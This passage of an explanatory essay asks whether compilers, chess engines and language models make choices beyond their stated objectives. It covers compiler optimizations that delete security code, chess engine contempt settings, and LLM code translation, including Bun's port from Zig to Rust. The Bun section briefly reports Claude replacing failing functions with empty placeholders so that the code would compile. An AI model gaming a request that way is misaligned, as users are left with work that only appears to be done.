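The problem remains hard even when a program has only finitely many possible states. It is then PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of those. If the programs also have no loops, the problem is co-NP-complete, which is easier in theory but still has no known polynomial-time solution.

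Compilers can still delete some dead stores without introducing leaks. Deng and Namjoshi also describe an algorithm that deletes a dead store only when it can establish that no new leak will follow. For example, it can delete a store that is always overwritten by a later store to the same variable. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but sometimes keeps a store it could have safely deleted, which makes the compiled program somewhat slower than it could be.

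Their definition also has gaps, which they acknowledge. If the original program exposes the last four digits of a credit card number and the optimized one exposes the whole number, the change counts as secure under their definition because both versions leak information about the card. So even if compilers are required to introduce no new leaks, someone still has to decide which leaks count as new.

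### Whose bug is it?

Xu and colleagues searched for such cases in complaints about GCC and another major compiler, Clang, and in the revision history of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They narrowed the material to 4,827 reports and spent about 1,500 hours analysing them. They confirmed 122 bugs, of 48 types, in which the compiler followed the language's rules but its optimizations created a security problem that the unoptimized program didn't have.

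In 95 of the 122 bugs, the compiler's assumptions conflicted with what the code was doing, most commonly the assumption that undefined behaviour never occurs. The other 27 involved properties that the language doesn't cover, such as how long a secret stays in memory or how long a calculation takes. About half of the bugs could crash a program, a fifth could make it hang and another fifth could leak information. The rest let someone bypass a security check. Because the researchers selected reports by keyword and studied only one large program, their counts don't measure how common such bugs are in software generally, but they do show that the problem occurs in real software. Xu and colleagues also cite the 2020 Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest where contestants exploited a compiler's deletion of a check to break out of the protected area in which the Chrome browser runs web pages.

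Compiler developers have usually denied that these are compiler bugs. According to Xu and colleagues, they tend to mark such reports "INVALID" because their reporting systems are for translation errors. D'Silva and colleagues recount that a GCC developer answered one complaint by stressing that the compiler tried to preserve only the semantics in the C standard. The developers have a good argument. The standard works as a contract that programmers can read in advance, and a compiler can't determine from `key = 0` alone whether the line protects a secret or is left over from an earlier draft. Preserving everything would also make programs slower. Xu and colleagues measured programs that took roughly three times as long to run with optimization switched off, and even that didn't prevent some of the bugs they had reproduced.

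Many programmers reply that nobody can realistically keep their side of this contract. The C standard has more than 200 rules about undefined behaviour. Xu and colleagues surveyed 62 people with an average of seven years' experience in C. About 90% knew what undefined behaviour was, but only 48% knew that compilers assume it never happens. They rated responsibility for bugs on a scale from 1 (entirely the programmer's) to 9 (entirely the compiler's). The average was 5.81 for bugs caused by that assumption and 5.87 for bugs involving properties outside the language. Both are slightly above the neutral 5, so this small group held compilers slightly more responsible than programmers.

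Programmers who know about the problem can't always fix it permanently. The Linux developers replaced an ordinary erasing instruction with one meant to survive optimization, but had to repair the replacement twice, once after GCC gained a new optimization and once for Clang. Marking a variable as volatile should also force the compiler to keep writes to it, but the CompCert manual quotes a study in which all thirteen C compilers tested handled volatile variables incorrectly in some situations.

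The contract argument also proves less than it may seem to, because the C standard permits GCC to delete the line that erases the key but doesn't require it to. *5.1.2.3 Program execution*, the part of the standard that deals with how programs run, lets a compiler's makers promise a closer match between source and compiled code than the standard demands. GCC's makers are therefore responsible for using the permission to delete the line.

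Both sides can agree on what the compiler did and what the standard allows. They disagree about what a compiler ought to preserve, and no test of its output can resolve that. In this respect, the deleted line is more like Ana's six night shifts than the Pentium's wrong quotient. D'Silva and colleagues decline to call compilers buggy for failing criteria they were never designed to meet. They propose including more of the machine's state in the definition of correctness, so that a proof could also cover the contents of memory.

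### Neutral relative to a public list

A compiler is neutral with respect to the properties it must preserve. Its choices don't affect those properties, so a programmer can swap one correct compiler for another without noticing any difference in them. The compiler may still consistently favor some outcomes over others where it has nothing to preserve, and the pressure for faster code makes this likely.

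The list is public, so programmers can read it before writing code and researchers can prove theorems about it. Csmith's testers could tell errors from permitted differences because the standard had already defined which differences were permitted. People can also change the list, but doing so can create problems for existing code. In 2011 a new version of the C standard added detailed rules for programs that do several things at once. As Xu and colleagues point out, older code that coordinated its tasks by other means could then be judged to contain undefined behaviour, even though nobody had changed it.

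A correct compiler is neutral toward the programmer's stated objective, which is the program as the standard defines it. The programmer may also intend a key to be erased from memory, which the standard does not cover. Anyone who describes a language model as a compiler for plain English would need a comparable list of what must be preserved in English.

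## Does a chess engine choose anything beyond winning?

A compiler has to preserve the many behaviours set out in a language standard, but the rules of chess give an engine only the result of the game to aim at. The user supplies a position and the engine returns a legal move. Every finished game is a win, a draw or a loss, which programmers usually score as 1, 0 and −1.

This objective is precise, but it often allows more than one best move. Every position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly, and any move that preserves that result is acceptable. In a lost position, every legal move is acceptable because they all lose against perfect play. A human player might then pick the move most likely to trick the opponent, but the objective gives an engine no reason to prefer it.

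### Three ways to win one position

For positions with few pieces, the complete set of acceptable moves is known. An *endgame tablebase* is a database that records the true result of every position with a given set of pieces. Programmers build it backwards from the end of the game:

1. They list all the positions and mark those in which one side is in checkmate.
2. They mark the positions from which a player can give mate in one move.
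3. They mark the positions in which every move by the opponent leads to one of those, and continue in this way, one move further from mate each time.
4. When the process reaches no new positions, the unmarked ones are draws.

Tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, except those where a player may still castle. About 424 trillion of the covered positions have exactly seven pieces.

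Suppose White has a king on b6 and a queen on c2, Black has a king on b8 and a rook on d1, and it is White's turn. (The letters stand for columns, from White's left, and the numbers for rows, from White's side.) At least three moves win by force:

| White's first move | How the game can continue | Moves to mate | Moves to the next capture, pawn move or mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to c7, check | The king has to go to a8, and the queen mates on a7 | 2 | 2 |
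| Queen takes the rook on d1 | King to c8, queen to d2, king to b8, and the queen mates on d8 | 3 | 1 |
| Queen to h2, check | King to a8, queen to h8, the rook blocks on d8, and the queen takes it with mate | 3 | 3 |

A program that ranks moves by distance to mate plays the queen to c7, while one that ranks them by distance to the next capture or pawn move takes the rook. Neither would play the queen to h2, which wins just as surely. The objective of winning rules out blunders such as moving the queen to d2, where the rook can take it, but doesn't distinguish among these three moves. Choosing among them takes about 1.6 bits of information (log<sub>2</sub>(3)), which come from the ranking the tablebase's makers adopted.

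The ranking can also change the result. Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Some tablebase wins take more than five hundred moves. A program that always follows the shortest route to mate may reach that fifty-move limit before it wins, while one that counts the moves to the next capture or pawn move can stay within it. Chess has a clearly defined objective with or without the rule, but the two objectives differ, so the user needs to know which one the table covers.

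### Estimating the result

A game starts with 32 pieces, far more than any tablebase can handle, so for most of the game an engine has to estimate. In the classic method, the engine builds a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. At some depth it stops and scores each position it has reached. It then works back to the current position, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply with the lowest score and that the engine will choose the move with the highest.

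For example, if one move allows replies that lead to scores of +1.2 and −0.3, it is worth −0.3, because the opponent will choose the second reply. If another move allows replies that lead to +0.4 and +0.5, it is worth +0.4, so the engine plays that move.

The scores come from an *evaluation function*. The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed one in 1950 along these lines, with each quantity standing for White's total minus Black's:

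score = 9 × queens + 5 × rooks + 3 × (bishops + knights) + pawns − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × legal moves

Shannon also gave the king a value so large that losing it outweighed everything else. In *Human Compatible*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell (2019) writes that chess programs checkmate their opponents more often by using an evaluation function, standard openings and endgame methods than they would by trying to reason all the way to mate.

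A chess engine's evaluation function estimates the true result of a position from factors such as weak pawns and the value of a rook, which aren't part of the rules of chess. This estimate largely determines which of several acceptable moves the engine selects. Since two positions rarely get exactly the same score, the engine usually reports a single best move, even where a complete tablebase, if one existed, might list five as equally good. In such a position, the engine is still choosing among equally good moves, but the user sees only a difference of a few hundredths of a point.

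### The queen that came out early

In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled a chess programmer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program amounted to an instruction to bring the queen out early.

Dennett didn't explain how the program acquired this habit, but Shannon's formula shows how one could arise. Suppose both players have moved the pawn in front of the king forward two squares. If White brings the queen out to h5, White will have 39 possible moves. If White moves a knight to f3 instead, White will have 27. At 0.1 points per move, the difference adds 1.2 points to the queen move's score, which is more than the value of a pawn. Black can then develop pieces while attacking the queen, but this drawback may take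 several moves to show up in White's score. A program that searches only a few moves ahead can therefore bring its queen out early in game after game, although its programmer only meant to reward active pieces.

According to Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007), Dennett holds that beliefs and intentions are theories people use to understand how something works. On that view, the programmer's remark can be a good theory of the rival program without implying that the program has an inner life. Like the alphabetical scheduling program's tendency to give Ana the night shifts, the rival program's habit was regular, predictable and unplanned.

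Anyone could check that Ana's rotas were valid, but no tablebase covers the opening in chess, so nobody can check that an early queen move keeps the best available result. The habit may be a style or an error. The chess objective determines which it is, but nobody has enough computing power to work out the answer.

### How much is a draw worth?

An engine that scores a draw as 0 will repeat moves to get one whenever it scores its other options even slightly lower. Against a much weaker opponent, this can throw away a likely win. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* describes a setting that programmers introduced to address this, which scores draws according to the opponent's strength. It makes a program avoid early draws against weaker opponents and seek them against stronger ones. The setting can misfire. At a 1990 championship, a program called Échec repeated moves in an almost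 won game because its setting gave the opponent too much "respect".

Costalba (2012) added a crude version of contempt to Stockfish, a widely used free engine, in *Dev Builds » 20121005-0628*. Stockfish measures scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. With contempt at 20, it scores a draw by repetition as −20. If continuing the game scores −10, the engine plays on, whereas with contempt at 0 it would take the draw.

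Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*, made 20 Stockfish's default contempt setting after tests, and called it a compromise because people used the engine for tournaments, opening preparation and analysis on web pages. Contempt of 40 gained about 30 Elo points against an older version that was about 130 points weaker. A player rated 400 Elo points above another should score about ten points out of eleven. Against the current version, 20 was the highest setting that passed a test for loss of strength, and 25 failed.

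Some people who analysed games disliked the compromise. In the forum thread *Stockfish no longer has contempt*, Birchfield (2021) complained that contempt inflated evaluations by 24 centipawns, including on websites where users couldn't turn it off. Birchfield compared this to a coach who deliberately overrates White's position on White's turn and Black's position on Black's. Another member replied that the developers wanted points in competition, and that quick analysis on a website was too rough for the difference to matter. A third pointed out that the websites could have set contempt to zero themselves. By then the developers had removed the option because they couldn't make it work with their new neural-network evaluation.

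A user who doesn't set the contempt gets a value somebody else chose, as with a calculator's rounding rule. Contempt also shows that "play to win" doesn't fully specify how an engine should play. The true result of a position assumes a perfect opponent, but real opponents make mistakes, and the best way to beat them depends on which mistakes they tend to make.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes how users of Leela, another strong engine, can make this decision themselves. They can enter both players' ratings, and a separate setting treats a draw as a loss for games that White has to win. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, describes the idea as asking for openings that maximise the chances against an opponent rated, say, 400 points lower.

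Contempt markedly changed Leela's style of play. In *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, Sadler (2024) gave Leela a common opening, and it proposed a pawn sacrifice on the fifth move that he had never considered. He then gave the positions to the engines Stockfish and Komodo, without Leela's contempt, and both played to bring the game back to "dull equality". Sadler also played Black against Leela and lost three games. He was struck that Leela kept the tension high, because he considered it normal for engines to exchange pieces and head for an even position.

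Three losses to a very strong engine show little about whether the pawn sacrifice is good, and Sadler himself called the line objectively dubious. His account is better evidence of how engines usually play. Their tendency to steer toward equality partly reflects a decision to score a draw as exactly 0, though players who have seen only that style may think the engines are simply playing the best moves.

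### AlphaZero and its ten players

Shannon chose the terms of his evaluation function by hand. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned its evaluation by playing against itself. Its only reward was the result of each game, so the reward did not favor one way of winning over another.

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, describe how AlphaZero selects a move. A neural network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move, *P*, and an estimate of the final result. The search then runs many simulations, each of which follows a path down the tree by choosing the move with the highest value of

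*Q* + *C* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average result the search has estimated for the move, *n* is how many times it has tried the move, *N* is how many times it has visited the position, and *C* controls how much it explores. The second part favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often and breaks ties at random.

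The training of AlphaZero's neural network influences both which moves the search examines and how it rates them. Chess has too many possible positions for AlphaZero to find a perfect strategy. Zahavy and colleagues write that it instead settles on one hopefully near-optimal solution, determined by its memory, computing power and training experience. A different training run could produce a different solution.

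To get different solutions on purpose, they trained a team of ten players that share one network, with a label that selects which player the network acts as. Player 0 was rewarded only for results. The other nine were also rewarded for placing their pieces differently from the most similar teammate. This extra reward fell to zero once the difference reached a chosen size, so that training could then focus on winning.

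The players developed recognisable habits. Player 2's king spent more time than the others' on the square it reaches by castling on the king's side. Player 3 castled later and occasionally on the queen's side. Player 5 tended to move the pawn in front of its king's knight one square and put a bishop behind it. In eight popular openings, the players chose different moves, all of which human grandmasters also play.

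Across 3,233 opening positions, the team produced an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each player ran 400 simulations. With 100,000 simulations, the average fell to 1.65, so some of the disagreement may have been error that a longer search corrected. The players still didn't agree on one move in every position. This would be expected if several moves were equally good, but it doesn't prove that they were.

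The experiment shows that engines can play in different styles and still be strong. The team's best player was about 30 Elo stronger than standard AlphaZero, and the team was about 50 Elo stronger when a selection rule picked among the players' moves, because different players specialised in different openings. Because the researchers rewarded variety, the experiment can't show how much ordinary engines differ from one another.

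### When the manner of play matters

A chess engine often has several acceptable moves and chooses among them systematically. Whether this gives it a direction of its own depends on whether the choice matters to the user, which varies by user.

A programmer who enters an engine in a tournament cares only about the results. In the position with the queen and rook, White scores the same whether it mates on the second move or the third, so swapping one tablebase for another doesn't matter to this programmer.

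A student who asks for the best move in the same position may care a good deal about which winning move the engine picks. Taking the rook teaches the student to remove the opponent's last piece and then give a standard mate, a simple plan that works in many games. The queen check on c7 wins faster but teaches a pattern that depends on exactly where the pieces stand. The student wants to learn, and the stated objective of finding the best move doesn't settle which lesson comes first.

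Analysts have a similar problem with the numbers an engine reports. *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* compares two graphs of a wild 1957 game by Mikhail Tal, a future world champion. The graph of centipawn scores looks fairly ordinary, but the graph of Leela's estimated chances of a win, a draw and a loss shows the chance of a draw shrinking move by move, which fits the writer's impression of the game much better. An analyst with only the first graph could miss what made the game remarkable, even if every score in it was accurate.

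An engine's style can also influence how people play. Zahavy and colleagues cite research that found AlphaZero had influenced the style of professional players. A player who prepares with Stockfish's default settings may bring different openings to a tournament than one who prepares with Leela's contempt setting. Both engines do what they were designed to do, but the choice between them can affect how their user plays.

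### The closed world of the board

These effects are modest compared with what a scheduling program can do to a nurse's weekends. Both programs have precisely defined objectives, but the engine's effects are smaller because it works in a *closed world*. Its only outputs are legal moves, and its objective concerns only the board. The search tree has no branch in which the engine bribes the arbiter or distracts the opponent, so no evaluation function can favour such a branch. More computing power would only let the engine look further into the same tree.

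In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that once AI systems leave the laboratory or artificially defined environments "such as the simulated chessboard", people have very little chance of specifying the systems' objectives completely and correctly. A chess engine's objective can be the result alone, because the engine cannot affect anything outside the game.

Russell is more cautious about saying such machines have aims. According to a review of *Human Compatible* by the AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, Russell argues that people understand real-world agency too crudely even to talk coherently about the "purpose" of AlphaGo. But AlphaGo's world is closed whether or not it wants to win, because all it can do is place a stone.

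The people who build the system around a chess engine limit it to chess moves. They pass it a position, accept a move in return and reject anything illegal. An AI agent that plays chess by running commands on a computer can do things other than make moves, even though the rules and the definition of a win are the same. Limiting an engine to moves also doesn't protect people who are affected by the moves themselves. If a hospital used a chess engine's move to decide whether Ana or Ben worked on Christmas night, the engine's choice between winning moves would matter to both of them.

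## Is a language model a compiler for plain English?

Chess engines and C compilers both take their input in a notation with published rules. Many programmers now describe a program in ordinary English and let a language model write the code. This looks a lot like compilation, since the model turns one text into another that a computer can run. If the comparison holds, people who program in English get the same guarantee as C programmers, and the model's choices never change what the request meant.

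### One more step up

In January 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted that English was the hottest new programming language. The programmer Vivek Haldar built on this remark in *LLMs are compilers*, arguing that a large language model (LLM) compiles English into a language such as C++, just as an ordinary compiler translates C++ for the processor. He cited a study in which Copilot, an early coding assistant, solved half of a set of introductory programming problems from the problem text alone and 60% of the rest after someone reworded the text, for a total of 80%. He also noted that when the code is wrong, developers tend to change the prompt or start again instead of debugging the code. He expected models to become as reliable as compilers eventually.

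Haldar also thinks programmers have had this argument before. In *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, he recounts how many of them resisted compilers in the 1950s. Fortran, the first widely used high-level language, could replace about 1,000 low-level instructions with about 50 statements. Programmers used to controlling every instruction asked how they could trust code they hadn't written. Yet a 1958 survey found that Fortran's compiler had produced more than half of the code running on IBM computers.

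The blogger Alperen Keles argues that a higher-level language is useful only if it takes some control away from the programmer. People who write in assembly language, a readable form of the processor's own instructions, decide where each piece of code sits in memory, while people who write in C leave that to the compiler. Since compilers also make decisions for their users, language models should be judged on whether anything limits their decisions, rather than on the fact that they make them.

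### Does randomness matter?

The most common objection is that compilers are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, and language models aren't. The security company Trail of Bits made this objection in December 2025, in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* The same prompt is likely to give different code on two runs, and even with the randomness set to zero, an update to the model can change the result.

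The computer scientist Lee Pike, in *AI Won't Eat Compilers*, argues that models are also far too unreliable. The code-hosting service GitHub reported running about 15,000 build jobs an hour in 2023, a tiny fraction of the world's total. A compiler must therefore fail far less than once in a billion uses, and Pike sees no way for language models to become that reliable. But he is writing about replacing the compilers of existing languages, whereas Haldar wants to put a model in front of those compilers.

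Haldar replied to the objection in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, arguing that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Programs already work despite the unpredictable timing of caches and memory management. Developers can handle a language model the same way, by writing clear specifications, testing the output and feeding failures back to the model.

Haldar is right that randomness doesn't settle the question. A C compiler may call the functions in `a() + b()` in a different order each time and still be correct, because C allows both orders. Someone could also easily make a language model deterministic by storing its first answer to every prompt and returning it whenever the prompt came up again.

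Making a language model deterministic would do little for the user. Trail of Bits points out that "add error handling to this function" could mean catching exceptions, checking the inputs, returning error codes or keeping a log. A model that always added a log would be as repeatable as a calculator, but no more likely to do what its users meant. If users cared which of the four they got, that model would also have a direction of its own, unlike a model that picked evenly among them. The alphabetical scheduling program was deterministic too, and it gave Ana every open night.

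### What does a request allow?

Keles argues that a language model would differ from a compiler even if it never made a mistake in the usual sense and always produced some plausible version of what the user asked for, because "give me a note-taking app" describes many different programs. He puts the number of reasonable ones at a billion. Taken literally, that means the model has to supply about 30 bits of information to select one. Its choices include how the app stores notes, how it handles errors, how secure it is and which cloud service it runs on.

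A C compiler may supply just as many bits, but the C standard specifies which behaviours a program allows, and no comparable document exists for English. An English request still rules out some programs. Everyone would agree that a note-taking app has to save notes, and that one which deletes them at midnight is wrong. But people could argue about many other programs, such as an app that saves notes without encrypting them. The set of acceptable programs has no definite boundary, so nobody can prove that a model has stayed inside it.

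Trail of Bits describes a case where this caused trouble. Vendetect, the company's tool for finding copied code, crashed on a developer's Mac. The developer asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for help. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, and rewrote it. This stopped the crash, but Vendetect no longer produced any output. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in a capital letter, which the Mac treated as the same name. Claude's version would have satisfied someone who wanted only to stop the crash, but it failed Vendetect's existing tests, in which the tool's developers had already written down what it should produce.

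Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, raises a different objection. All the major compilers have bugs, he writes, but when someone reports one, the developers can find the faulty code, repair it and add a test that stops the bug from coming back. Nobody can reliably repair a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, in this way. The model's maker can retrain it or add instructions, but can't be sure that the fault has gone for good.

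People also have to agree that something is a fault before anyone can repair it. GCC's developers could reject a complaint about a deleted safety check by citing the C standard. If a user complains about unencrypted notes, neither the user nor the model's maker has such a document to cite.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic case against programming in English in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). He argued that formal notation is valuable because a few simple rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. English feels natural, he wrote, because it lets people easily make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He doubted that instructing machines in English would save people any work, because they would have to work harder to make themselves understood. He guessed that if computers had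 accepted only natural language from the start, computer science would have consisted mainly of finding a way from there to a well-defined formal system.

Haldar answers Dijkstra in *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*. ("Vibe-coding" means building software by prompting a model, often without reading the code.) Haldar accepts Dijkstra's argument for operating systems and basic algorithms, where programmers can say exactly what counts as correct. But he argues that most modern applications have no clear notion of correctness. Managers write the specifications in ordinary language, engineers interpret them, and everyone finds out what they want by trying successive versions.

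This is a good defence of using language models, but it weakens the comparison with compilers. If nobody yet knows what the correct behaviour is, a translation has no meaning to preserve. The model is then doing the work of the engineer who interprets the manager's memo and makes many decisions the manager never hears about. Haldar himself agrees in *Metaphors for thinking about LLMs* that no single metaphor fits perfectly and that programming with these models feels new.

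### Imprompt and its compilers

Wu, Yang and Murali (2026), in *IMPROMPT*, try to make prompts more formal with Imprompt, a small language for writing them as structured programs. The command `reason` gives the model a task, `as` requires its answer to have a certain type, such as true or false, and `say` produces output. One of their example programs checks whether someone may use copyrighted material without permission. It prompts the model to assess first whether the new work is highly transformative, and then whether the harm to the copyright holder's business is negligible. If both answers are true, the program outputs "Likely Fair Use."

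Wu and colleagues define two compilers for Imprompt. One turns the whole program into a single prompt, and the other takes the model through it step by step. They then need to say what a correct compilation is. They can't give `reason` a fixed meaning, because its result depends on what the model answers, so they borrow the approach behind CompCert's theorem. In words, their condition is that any observable behaviour of the compiled program is an acceptable behaviour of the source program. With *P* for the program, σ for its input data and Comp for the compiler, the formula they print is:

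for every *B*, (*P*, σ) ⇓ *B* ⇒ Comp(*P*, σ) ⇓ *B*

This runs the opposite way from their wording. It requires the compiled program to be capable of every behaviour the source allows, but permits it to do other things as well. The formula that matches their words, and CompCert's theorem, is:

for every *B*, Comp(*P*, σ) ⇓ *B* ⇒ (*P*, σ) ⇓ *B*

Suppose that for some book the source program allows two outputs, "Likely Fair Use." and "Borderline Case." A compiled program that always produces the first meets the requirement as stated in words, but it fails the printed formula because it never produces the second. The formula would accept a program that can produce both and sometimes produces an output the source doesn't allow, which the wording rules out. Wu and colleagues call their approach "backward simulation", the usual name for the requirement as worded, so the printed formula is probably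 a slip.

Correcting the formula still doesn't give Imprompt a guarantee like CompCert's. CompCert's theorem compares the compiled code with a meaning that the definition of C fixed beforehand. Wu and colleagues write that "every compiler *defines* a semantics for Imprompt", so the acceptable behaviours are whatever the compiled program does, and no compiler could fail the test. Two compilers could give opposite verdicts on the same book, and each would be correct by its own semantics. Wu and colleagues therefore compare their compilers by success rates on test cases, which apply an external standard. One of their two case studies has 276 cases in which a model applies the text of statutes.

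Wu and colleagues prove that the single-prompt compiler's output always fits the pattern that the program's types allow, so a model that has to answer true or false can't write an essay. The proof doesn't cover whether the answer is right, or even whether it makes sense. They acknowledge that Imprompt accepts a program that asks what day of the week it is and requires the answer to be true or false.

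### When the source is a programming language

A model's translation of a C program can be definitely right or wrong, because C programs have a defined meaning. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested such translations in *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, using a benchmark called CompilerEval. They asked four models to translate 20 short C routines, for tasks such as multiplying matrices and rotating images, into assembly code. They then ran the results and checked them against code from ordinary compilers.

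The best of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced correct code 27.85% of the time for x86 processors, 35.02% for ARM and 32.30% for RISC-V. Most failures were easy to notice. Of about 18,400 errors across the four models, about 16,200 were cases where the code never became a runnable program, for example because it contained invalid instructions. Only 622 were wrong results from programs that ran, although the rejected code might also have given wrong results if it had run.

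These models date from 2024, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers could calculate them only because an ordinary compiler supplied the right answer for each routine, so the same method can't measure how often a model correctly compiles "give me a note-taking app".

*The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, concludes that whenever a model changes code directly, something else has to validate the result. The survey also describes a safer arrangement, in which the model only selects from optimizations that a compiler already offers. Any valid selection then gives a valid translation, much as a chess engine can return only legal moves.

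People can disagree about a translation even when the source language has a semantics. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds 1 to a whole number, and all three produced the obvious Python version. The company objects that this changes the meaning, because if the number is already the largest C's integer type can hold, adding 1 is undefined behaviour in C, whereas Python returns a larger number.

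The translation is, however, correct by CompCert's definition. The C and Python versions return the same result for every number where C defines one. For the largest number, C allows any behaviour, including Python's. The translation could cause trouble only for a developer who relies on their own compiler wrapping the number round. This can happen, as Trail of Bits also notes, but an ordinary C compiler can break the same developer's code by deleting an overflow check.

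### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger translation by a language model. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it kept having memory errors. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun into Rust. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this account comes from an interested party.

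The work took 11 days, and Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. He ran about 50 automated workflows, in which one copy of Claude translated a file and two others looked for faults in the result. The copies then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors before turning to the failing tests. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and eventually every test passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

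The port depended on those tests. As Willison (2026) points out, they were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could check both versions of Bun. They make about a million checks, and passing them is strong evidence that the Rust version behaves as expected in the cases Bun's developers thought to test, but it doesn't prove that the two versions always behave alike. CompCert's theorem, by contrast, covers every safe program and every possible run.

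Sumner gives examples of faults that the Rust compiler accepted but the reviewing copies of Claude caught. In one, the new code asked a library to close a connection a moment later but released the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have gone on using that memory and then released it a second time. At another point, Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, and Claude replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which met the request as worded. Claude stopped doing this within hours after he changed the instructions.

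Sumner wanted the Rust version to keep Bun's behaviour but not its crashes, and CompCert's definition similarly lets the compiler remove a failure. Some users may rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic's coding tool has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner, quoted by Willison, reports that "barely anyone noticed". That is reassuring, but users only notice the differences they run into.

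### Djinnlang and the unambiguity condition

Tests can check only a limited number of cases. A proof can cover every input, but it needs a formal statement of what to prove. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents a programming language designed around this idea. A human writes only a formal specification, which states what the output must be like without giving steps for calculating it. A language model then writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A program called a verifier checks the proof mechanically and accepts or rejects the result.

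One of their examples is a five-line specification for `max`, a function that returns the largest number in a list. The first line gives the input, a list of whole numbers, and the output, a whole number `r`. The second requires the list to have at least one element. The rest sets two conditions on the output, that `r` is in the list and that no element exceeds `r`. The programmer writes the second condition as `x <= r`, where `x` stands for each element in turn. The order of these two conditions doesn't matter.

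An ordinary specification might leave the model several acceptable outputs to choose from. Djinnlang doesn't allow this. Let pre(*x*) mean that the input *x* is permitted, and *q*(*x*, *o*) that the output *o* satisfies the specification for that input. The model has to prove two things about the specification itself. The first is *unambiguity*:

for all *x*, *o*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>2</sub>: pre(*x*) ∧ *q*(*x*, *o*<sub>1</sub>) ∧ *q*(*x*, *o*<sub>2</sub>) ⇒ *o*<sub>1</sub> = *o*<sub>2</sub>

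In words, if two outputs both satisfy the specification for the same input, they are the same output. The second is *existence*:

for all *x*: pre(*x*) ⇒ there is an *o* such that *q*(*x*, *o*)

So every permitted input has at least one acceptable output and at most one. For the list 3, 7, 5, the conditions in `max` work like this:

| Conditions in the specification | Values of `r` they allow |
|---|---|
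| No element exceeds `r` | 7, 8, 9 and every larger whole number |
| `r` is in the list | 3, 5 and 7 |
| Both | 7 |

To prove this for lists in general, suppose *o*<sub>1</sub> and *o*<sub>2</sub> both satisfy the specification. Since *o*<sub>1</sub> is in the list and no element exceeds *o*<sub>2</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub> is at most *o*<sub>2</sub>. By the same reasoning, *o*<sub>2</sub> is at most *o*<sub>1</sub>, so they are equal. An output exists because every non-empty list has a largest element. If the programmer forgot to exclude empty lists, the existence proof would fail, because an empty list has no elements.

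A complete compilation has these steps:

1. A conventional program translates the specification into Dafny, an existing language with its own verifier. It also produces a list of statements to prove and leaves blanks for the code and the proofs.
2. The language model fills in the blanks.
3. Djinnlang's checking tool translates the specification again, in case anything has tampered with the first translation. It confirms that the model has left the statements unchanged and hasn't used commands that would let it assume what it ought to prove.
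4. Dafny's verifier checks the proofs. If any of them fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.
5. When everything passes, Dafny's ordinary compiler produces the finished program.

Many different programs can still meet the specification, but they must all return the same output. This makes Djinnlang stricter than C, which allows a compiler to produce either AB3 or BA3. The language model therefore has no more freedom over the output than a calculator does.

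### Who makes the choice instead?

The ward manager's request for one available nurse on every shift is satisfied by 64 rotas, so it would fail Djinnlang's unambiguity condition. She could add that Ana and Ben must each work three of the six open nights, but that still leaves 20 rotas. To leave only one, she might ask for the rota that comes first in alphabetical order. Ana would then work the first three open nights and Ben the last three. If the sixth fell on Christmas, Ben would work it because of a rule that the manager had added only so that her request would compile.

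Henniger and colleagues use the same kind of rule in one of their test programs, a Sudoku solver. When a puzzle has several solutions, the specification requires the one whose digits come first in numerical order. This is harmless in a Sudoku. For a rota, the unambiguity condition means that whoever writes the specification is responsible for the choice, instead of the model. That person may not think hard about it either, but Ben can at least read the rule and object.

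### What it costs and what it leaves out

Henniger and colleagues gave three specifications to two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and both proved everything required. The table gives the time and estimated price of a first working version.

| Program | Lines of specification | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 1.8 hours, $51 | 13 minutes, $4.31 |
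| File compressor | 81 | 6.3 hours, $236 | 23 minutes, $8.87 |
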